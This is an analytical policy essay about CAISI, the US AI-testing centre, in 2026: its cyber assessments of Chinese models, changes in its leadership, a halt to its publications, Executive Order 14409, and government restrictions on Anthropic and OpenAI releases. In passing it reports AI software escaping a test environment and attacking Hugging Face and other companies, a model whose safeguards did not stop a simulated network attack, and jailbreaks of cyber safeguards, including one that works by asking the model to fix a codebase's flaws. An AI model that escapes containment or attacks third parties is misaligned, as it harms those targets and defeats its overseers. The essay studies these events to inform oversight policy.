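On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and promised the weights by 27 July, so the testers presumably used a hosted version. The institutes wrote that the hosting set-up had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They compared the model with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model for cyber work, and with the leading American models.

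One of the tests, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the top American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

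The other test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying the attack, and it finished in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

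The American models ran with their outer safeguards off, so the figures show more capability than an ordinary customer could get. The institutes disclosed this, along with the fact that the network had no active defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark.

British involvement probably made the findings more credible. UK AISI has no duty to secure American dominance, and the joint text does not call Kimi K3 "adversary AI". Lutnick welcomed the result as proof that America still led. Ro Khanna, a critic of how the administration runs CAISI, quoted the finding about safeguards as established fact.

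But a joint test can't reveal a mistake that both partners made, and UK AISI depends on the goodwill of the same American developers as CAISI does. UK AISI's separate work on GLM-5.2 is better support for CAISI's findings. Using its own set of narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI found the model comparable to Opus 4.6, the same conclusion CAISI had reached about its cyber abilities.

That separate work was also framed less competitively. UK AISI began with the benefits of open models, such as privacy and freedom to adapt them. It reported that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and treated the gap as the time defenders have to prepare. It also said its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were out, which would be a better check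 on the July findings than the joint signature.

### The missing findings on propaganda

In a June 2026 letter to the White House, Budd wrote that CAISI's public research helped developers and businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His praise is unsurprising, since he had led the senators who asked for such work, but he was right that buyers need it. Congressional committees were investigating the use of Chinese models by companies such as Airbnb and Cursor, a maker of coding software, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. In July, Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on government agencies and contractors using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Few companies could run a 19-benchmark evaluation before choosing a model,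 and a legislator considering a ban would also benefit from one.

Allied countries have the same need, particularly on propaganda. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Communist Party's guidance. It warned that Europeans could meet Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from. However, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it (trained on its outputs) said there was. Nobody can safely assume either result for a new product, so each one needs testing.

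CAISI did publish such tests in 2025. The last seems to be from December, when it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Agreement was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. This breakdown by language is more useful to a buyer than "four times as many", because it shows which users are likely to meet the problem. The 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain nothing comparable.

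On 13 August 2026 Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why, calling it a "refusal to publish findings" on content manipulation and pointing out that Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to do this work (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and requested an answer by 1 September. Lutnick does not appear to have replied publicly.

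Khanna was right about what was missing, but the reason is unclear. The White House's general restriction on CAISI's publications came in June, a month after the V4 Pro report had left the subject out, and CAISI went on publishing about Chinese models in July. CAISI may have run the tests and kept the results private, been short of staff, or decided that cyber-attacks mattered more. The Action Plan asked for publication only "as appropriate", which gave CAISI wide discretion over what to release.

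The omission makes it harder to judge CAISI's independence. Without the propaganda scores, its 2026 reports look more like neutral engineering and less like the "hit piece" that Hartford complained about. Dropping the scores made the centre more credible if its scientists did so because the test was crude, but less independent if a minister or the White House told them to.

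## The turnover of CAISI's directors and the halt to its public reports

Three people ran CAISI between April and July 2026. In those months the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government has confirmed some of this, but most of the explanations come from people who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal.

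### Collin Burns's four days

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's slightly different summary of the Post's reporting, the White House had only then realised where Burns used to work.

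His departure is certain, because the Commerce Department had a successor about a week later, but the reason for it is less certain. No official seems to have given one on the record, though the anonymous account fits what was already public. Earlier in the year, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

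OpenAI or Google might reasonably object to a director like Burns, a former Anthropic employee, because CAISI's director can see unreleased models from competing companies. But an agency with that worry would normally deal with it before the director started, using a rule that covered every developer. The White House doesn't seem to have had such a rule. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, and the Post's sources described an objection to only one company.

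If they were right, a director's job at CAISI depended on the White House's opinion of a former employer, which seriously weakens the case that the centre is politically independent. Nobody has shown that the White House interfered with a test. But any later director would know how quickly the job could end, and might hesitate to report findings the White House would dislike.

Developers also had reason to be nervous. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model gives the government evidence of the model's weaknesses, and this government had apparently just removed an official because it disliked his old employer. Anthropic had the most to fear, but it doesn't seem to have pulled back. On 5 May, less than two weeks after Burns left, a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing". Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI later tested the Anthropic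 model that the government forced offline. The three new developers also signed, though they had probably begun negotiating before Burns's removal.

None of this proves that companies trust CAISI, since a company that fears the White House may share more to stay out of trouble.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a much safer choice politically. He had already worked for Trump, running the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of the president's first term, and had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. None of the jobs MeriTalk lists was at an AI developer, so Fall was arguably more independent of the industry than Burns.

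### The deleted announcement

Fall made his best-known statement as director when the three new agreements were announced on 5 May, saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation.

In early December, the centre's list of publications and news on the NIST website still went straight from the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May to the July assessment of GLM-5.2. It did include two other agreements, one with OpenMined, a non-profit, and one with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying.

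Deleting the page didn't cancel the agreements, and two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing to test frontier models. Press coverage preserved much of the page's text, but the public lost the closest thing it had to an official description of the agreements' terms.

The Washington Post tied the deletion to a contest between the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cyber policy, which Sean Cairncross then led. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much of that work the public should see. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent,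 the treasury secretary.

According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official told The Information in October that Howard Lutnick himself had, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, to co-manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when the page disappeared, and the two departments were not simply at odds. But a Commerce official has a motive to describe a loss of control as an invitation. A White House official, however, told the same outlet that "coordination problems" with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House.

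The contest was probably real, but no one has shown that it caused the deletion. Commerce could have taken the page down for a more ordinary reason, such as a developer's objection to the wording. Either way, the companies that had signed agreements with a measurement agency in one department could no longer be sure which officials they were dealing with, because people in another part of government were competing for the agency's work.

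### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

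No copy of the order has been published. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the order.

Several later references to the halt rely on the same Journal article, so they don't independently confirm it. Senator Ted Budd cited the article in his June letter to the White House, and Ro Khanna cited it in his August letter to Lutnick. Transformer stated the halt as fact without naming a source. The order very likely existed, since the administration could have called the story false and apparently didn't. Its scope is much harder to establish. Gizmodo wrote that CAISI had to "pause" its reports, whereas Budd (2026) referred to a direction to "cease" publication, and outsiders don't know which kinds of report the order covered.

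### What CAISI published afterwards

Publication resumed within about six weeks, at least for Chinese models. The list on NIST's website contains these items from after the halt:

| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | An open Chinese model |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | The cyber abilities of a Chinese model |
| After 14 August 2026 | Item on GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's next open model |
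| October or November 2026 | Key practices for incident readiness and response | Preparing for incidents while training and testing models |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Measuring how much a model helps people do a task |

The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November, in the story on ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre was still issuing guidance two weeks later, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments until 22 February 2027.

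CAISI still published no separate assessment of an American model, but it hadn't published one before June either. The list shows one model assessment in the first half of 2026 and two in July alone, so someone who had read it but not the Journal might never have noticed a halt.

The order may have covered everything, and officials may have later made an exception for Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report fits this fairly well. CAISI dated it 8 July and NIST released it nine days later, which would have given the White House time to approve it, though nine days is also a normal delay for a government report. Alternatively, the order may have concerned only American frontier models from the start. In that case, it stopped reports that CAISI was planning or might have written, and perhaps its contributions to developers' system cards, which would fit CAISI's absence from OpenAI's July card.

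On either reading, CAISI's published results as a whole favour American companies, even if every number is correct. This makes CAISI look less independent of both ministers and developers.

### The case for secrecy

Officials had a difficult problem in June. Anthropic had first given Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations so they could look for security vulnerabilities. In the week of the Journal's story, it released a public version with additional guardrails. A detailed CAISI report then could have shown attackers which kinds of target the model was good at breaking into, and helped a foreign intelligence service decide which company's weights were most worth stealing. Budd, who wanted the reports to continue, agreed in his letter that the government "can't ignore the risk of exfiltration".

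Developers also have secrets to protect. Even a single score for an unreleased model would show rivals how far a company had got. A developer that expects the government to publish findings about its model may send the model later, or send less of it. Testers can therefore get better access by promising not to publish, and companies might privately have welcomed the halt.

These arguments better support delaying or editing reports than withholding them. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent before publishing an account of them, and UK AISI protects individual companies by pooling results in its trends report. NIST still describes the centre's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations", so the centre's findings are not classified by default.

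The choice of what to publish also fits the official reason badly. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so nobody can stop attackers from using it. If the aim was to keep attackers from learning which models are useful to them, a report rating an open model's cyber abilities is an odd one to release first. Officials may have judged, defensibly, that warning American businesses mattered more than the risk of informing criminals. But a wish to protect American developers' secrets or reputations explains the pattern at least as well as fear of attackers does.

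### The case against it

The day the story came out, Janet Egan, a policy researcher, accepted that involving national security officials was essential, but wrote that hiding CAISI's evaluations "doesn't make the field more secure" and "just means fewer eyes on the science". Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, shared her post and called the news "important. and scary."

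Egan's point about the science matters in practice because a poor test set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Outside researchers can notice such a mistake when CAISI publishes its methods and results together, but few can once the results circulate only inside government. Because CAISI has a small staff, it probably needs this help more than UK AISI does.

The draft guidance on uplift is only a partial substitute for public reports. Readers can comment on CAISI's advice for running uplift studies, but they can't check whether CAISI followed it when testing a particular American model.

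The halt to CAISI's public reports also makes it harder for developers to compare their models with others. Each company tests its models differently, so the scores in two system cards often can't be compared. CAISI runs several companies' models through the same tests, as it did in May when it scored GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on one scale. A developer can use such results to see how its models compare and whether its own testers have missed something. CAISI's reports on Chinese models still provide some of these comparisons, but only for the American models it chooses to include.

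OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story, according to Gizmodo. It could sincerely support CAISI's testing and still prefer that the findings about OpenAI's models stay private.

Budd sent his letter on 26 June, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) made it public four days later. Budd, a Republican like the president, worded his objection gently. He praised the expertise of the NSA, which the executive order had given a large role, and argued that the agency and CAISI should work together. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

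He argued mainly that open findings help all the various outside groups that companies already use to test their models. He also thought CAISI's staff had become a trusted resource for leading American developers. He gave no example of a developer saying so, though OpenAI's support suggests it.

Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI. He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House, which fits the later report that Cairncross and Kratsios were co-managing the centre. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after he wrote. The letter may have helped, but the "pause" may have been due to end anyway. Neither man seems to have replied publicly.

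Unlike the removal of Burns, the halt to public reports prevents outsiders from judging CAISI's work for themselves. Readers who know that the White House can dismiss a director may still examine a published report for signs of pressure and decide that the work is sound. Some critics fear that findings have been altered. There is no public evidence of this, but outsiders have no way to find out for unpublished tests of American models.

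### Who leads the centre now

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking the job. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the reasons for Burns's departure are not on the record. The department gave no explanation, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

Khanna later wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but Axios, Quartz and MeriTalk all reported that Fall had resigned. During Fall's three months, officials outside CAISI stopped its reports and, by Transformer's account, paid little attention to its tests when deciding what to do about Anthropic's models. Both gave him reason to be frustrated, but there is no evidence that he left because of either.

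Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks before. The Commerce Department promised CAISI a permanent head within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November, more than three months later, that Raman was still acting director. CAISI's appropriation is about 0.5 per cent of NIST's budget, so he presumably gives it a small share of his attention.

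The centre's formal leadership may matter less than it did. In October, according to Reuters, the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials out of Commerce and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press's sources described the reporting line as only informal. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

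Cairncross then lost his own job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is to replace him (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). Jay Clayton will run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms her (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and, since October, Trump's "AI czar". If the October plan went ahead and he inherited Cairncross's part in it, three of the people who run the government's tests of commercial AI now report to the head of the US intelligence agencies.

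## Executive Order 14409 and the limits on new model releases

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. Developers take part voluntarily. Ten days after the signing, though, the government used a different legal power against Anthropic, which withdrew its two newest models. The White House soon asked OpenAI to limit its next release to government-approved partners. A company deciding what to show CAISI or the NSA now has to consider those episodes as well as the order's wording.

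### How section 3 works

Trump assigned the work to the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks). They had 60 days to set up the process in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

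1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
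3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order are a maximum, and they come before a model's release to the trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. A developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. An AFP story in TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), instead described the 30 days as a review before public release. The Congressional Research Service warned that reviews might be too short to find the risks, and that there would be gaps if major developers declined to take part.

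Early access for partners is sensible because a model that finds software flaws quickly can help repair them as well as exploit them, so defenders benefit from a head start. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. The three officials must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model. CAISI may still have a part, since the order allows for coordination with other agencies, and Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role. Its role is still much smaller than in 2025, when Howard Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact for testing. A week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told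 the centre to pause its public reports.

The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would make the final decision. It pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret, and that nobody outside government will get to comment on them. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it hard to game, as with CAISI's private tests, and prevents attackers from using it as a list of what is worth trying. But a developer would struggle to dispute a decision based on tests it has never seen, and the agencies are to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

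### What the order promises developers

Government access to a covered model is to come with "appropriate" requirements in several areas:

- confidentiality and nondisclosure, so that officials don't pass on what they learn
- cybersecurity, so that outsiders can't steal the model from the government
- insider risk, meaning theft or leaks by people with authorised access
- protection of intellectual property
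- use, which presumably limits what agencies may do with a model besides testing it

On paper, this covers most of what a developer would worry about when lending a model to a spy agency. However, Trump did not define "appropriate", and the order ends with the usual clause that it creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. A developer whose model leaked could not sue under the order and would need its own contract. Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the terms carefully before opting in. It also warned that a court might later demand the vulnerability information companies had given to the clearinghouse that the order set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

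The promise about use matters because the agencies want to use these models themselves. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA may therefore test a model that it also hopes to use in its own work. The developer could gain a large customer, but the terms on which it lends the model for testing become more important.

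Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from basing a licensing system on section 3, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls.

### The unpublished framework

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the voluntary framework was finished on time. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Unlike the benchmark Trump had ordered, the framework was not classified, and policymakers expected to read it. The official said the government wasn't going to "broadcast" such things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

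Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August White House staff went over the final version with companies that reportedly included those three as well as Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said that the framework would not apply to open models. The exemption is odd for security, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. But open models still trail the best closed ones, and the White House can't expect Moonshot or DeepSeek to send their models to the NSA. In practice, a review of open models would have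 applied only to companies such as Meta and Nvidia, while their Chinese competitors could release models without review. Trump had said the week before that he didn't want restrictions to mean that "all of a sudden we come in second to China".

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Those companies already share the most with CAISI and UK AISI.

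The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyber-attacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had new reasons to want them. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later said the models had targeted three more companies. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Even an administration with no interest in CAISI's remit and no quarrel with any developer might have tightened its checks after these incidents.

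Little information has come out since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the participating companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

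Critics of the secrecy came from several political camps. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because the White House had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays a similar warning about who "gets a head start in the AI race".

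The complaint is strongest for a small company with a good closed model, which would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. An open-source developer loses less if the framework doesn't apply to it. Less may also be hidden than critics fear, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. But outsiders still can't check whether the order's protections became binding terms. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* called for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

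### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included foreign nationals inside the US and the company's own foreign employees. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

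In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. It advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic wrote that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company believed someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

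This account comes from Anthropic, which had just lost its newest products, and the government has not published its own. But some of it is easy to believe. In April OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI is not known to have received a directive. Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, after thousands of hours of attempts by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. If both accounts are right, the government treated the model with the smaller known weakness more strictly.

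One possible justification is that a narrow gap in a very capable model's safeguards might be more dangerous than a wide gap in a weaker model's. The government may also have known of something worse than Anthropic had seen. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

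The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a new classifier to block attempts to exploit the models. The department had never explained the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Anthropic presumably learned something in private, since it would be hard to build the classifier without knowing what to block.

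### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

Later in June, two White House offices, ONCD and the science office, asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told employees that this way of releasing models was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work with the government and the industry on something more sustainable. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July.

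Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the request was not simply a reaction to the trouble over Fable. The source also said that the White House had been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities, and attributed the intervention to "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman that week, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. "Approved" is a strange word for a voluntary process, but it comes from an unnamed source's account of the conversation.

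In mid-July the government reportedly extended this approach to programmes the companies already ran, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which gave selected organisations early access to models for cyber defence. Each company had previously chosen its own partners, but CNBC's sources said the partner lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One source said that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models.

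If that is accurate, officials went beyond the order in two ways. Trump had written that developers and the government would "collaborate" to select partners, which suggests that either could propose a partner and neither could decide alone. He also assigned the clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but did not mention who should receive a model.

A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary". This is legally correct, because no statute required OpenAI to agree and the order created no penalty for refusing. But it is much less convincing as a description of the choice OpenAI faced. The government had just shown that it could take a competitor's models away from every customer on a Friday evening, so OpenAI's executives would have been unwise to ignore a request that month.

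The companies had expected this. In May, people at the top AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House's plans, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that they were doing so partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

### CAISI's part in the Anthropic decision

Transformer described CAISI as only "peripherally involved" in the decisions about both companies. Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on the capabilities of Anthropic's model. CAISI also ran its own tests days before the model went offline, but they seem to have had little influence.

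The evidence for this is mostly about which officials were involved. Transformer cites Politico's list of those who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, which included Sean Cairncross, Scott Bessent, Lutnick, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose responsibilities include export controls. Nobody from CAISI or NIST was on the list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

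The list of names doesn't show whether CAISI influenced the decision. Lutnick or Kessler could have raised CAISI's results, and nobody outside government knows what those were. If the centre had found a serious weakness, the decision might have followed its advice. But Anthropic's statement suggests otherwise. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a single potential jailbreak, which somebody had shared with officials. If CAISI's own tests had prompted the directive, the government would probably have had more to show the company.

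Developers could take some comfort that there is no sign the government used Anthropic's voluntary disclosures to government testers against the company. Such use would do the most damage to voluntary testing. But Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and this cooperation does not appear to have protected the company when officials became alarmed. If test results don't affect the decisions that matter most to a company, it has less reason to help produce them.

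### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had reasons to distrust the administration that were unrelated to model testing. About three months before the directive, during a dispute over military use of its models, the Pentagon's supply chain designation had "effectively blacklisted" the company, according to Axios. If Anthropic became more guarded with the government afterwards, that dispute alone might explain it, without CAISI's security remit or Trump's order.

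The quarrel might also explain the directive. Zafar linked the restrictions to the designation, and the companies' different treatment is consistent with that link. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal instruction, with no specific explanation, three days after its own launch.

I don't think hostility fully explains the intervention, because by early May the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models. Senior officials then pushed to reopen access within weeks. OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not blacklisted, also had to limit its release. The models' hacking ability probably explains why the government intervened with both companies, and the old quarrel may explain why it was rougher with Anthropic. Timing could also explain the rougher treatment, since GPT-5.6 was still unreleased and officials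 could ask OpenAI to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use.

The designation did not stop Anthropic from sharing with the US government. The two were still working together on tests of Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, well after the Pentagon's decision. There is no record of Anthropic sharing less since then, and any such change would be easier to attribute to the directive than to the designation.

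### Whether sharing now carries a cost

A developer that shows the government a model with strong cyber abilities can now expect some delay, and officials may have a say in who gets the model first. Both put the developer at a disadvantage. Rivals can release something similar during the delay, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported on the partner lists. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called Kimi K3's release "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

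But a company would not necessarily avoid these burdens by withholding its model from the government before launch. The government can issue an export directive about a model it has never tested, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can report it. OpenAI, which gave the White House early access, had to accept a limited release. Anthropic had to switch off products that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's outcome looks less severe, but Anthropic had also shared its model before launch, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing early helps a company. Both companies' models were very good at hacking, which seems to be why the government intervened.

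The framework could still make developers less candid. A company that suspects its model is near the secret threshold has a reason to avoid asking the NSA's director for a decision, or to put little effort into finding the model's full abilities beforehand. It could also release the model openly, if the reported exemption holds, which would leave the government with less control than before. Ropes & Gray instead expected companies to face pressure to take part, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" and companies that stay out may suffer for it.

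No developer is known to have stopped sharing with CAISI because of the events of that summer. Anthropic resumed working with the officials who had restricted its models, and the big companies sent staff to the White House in August. After June, though, fear of the government would explain such cooperation about as well as trust would. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

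In August, Axios could not determine whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The UK did not respond to Axios's requests for comment.

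## The White House request to keep new models from UK testers

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office, which three months earlier had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

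Officially, the White House was asking to go first and did not object to British testing itself. A senior administration official told Politico that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, placed the request in the context of a series of recent incidents involving AI.

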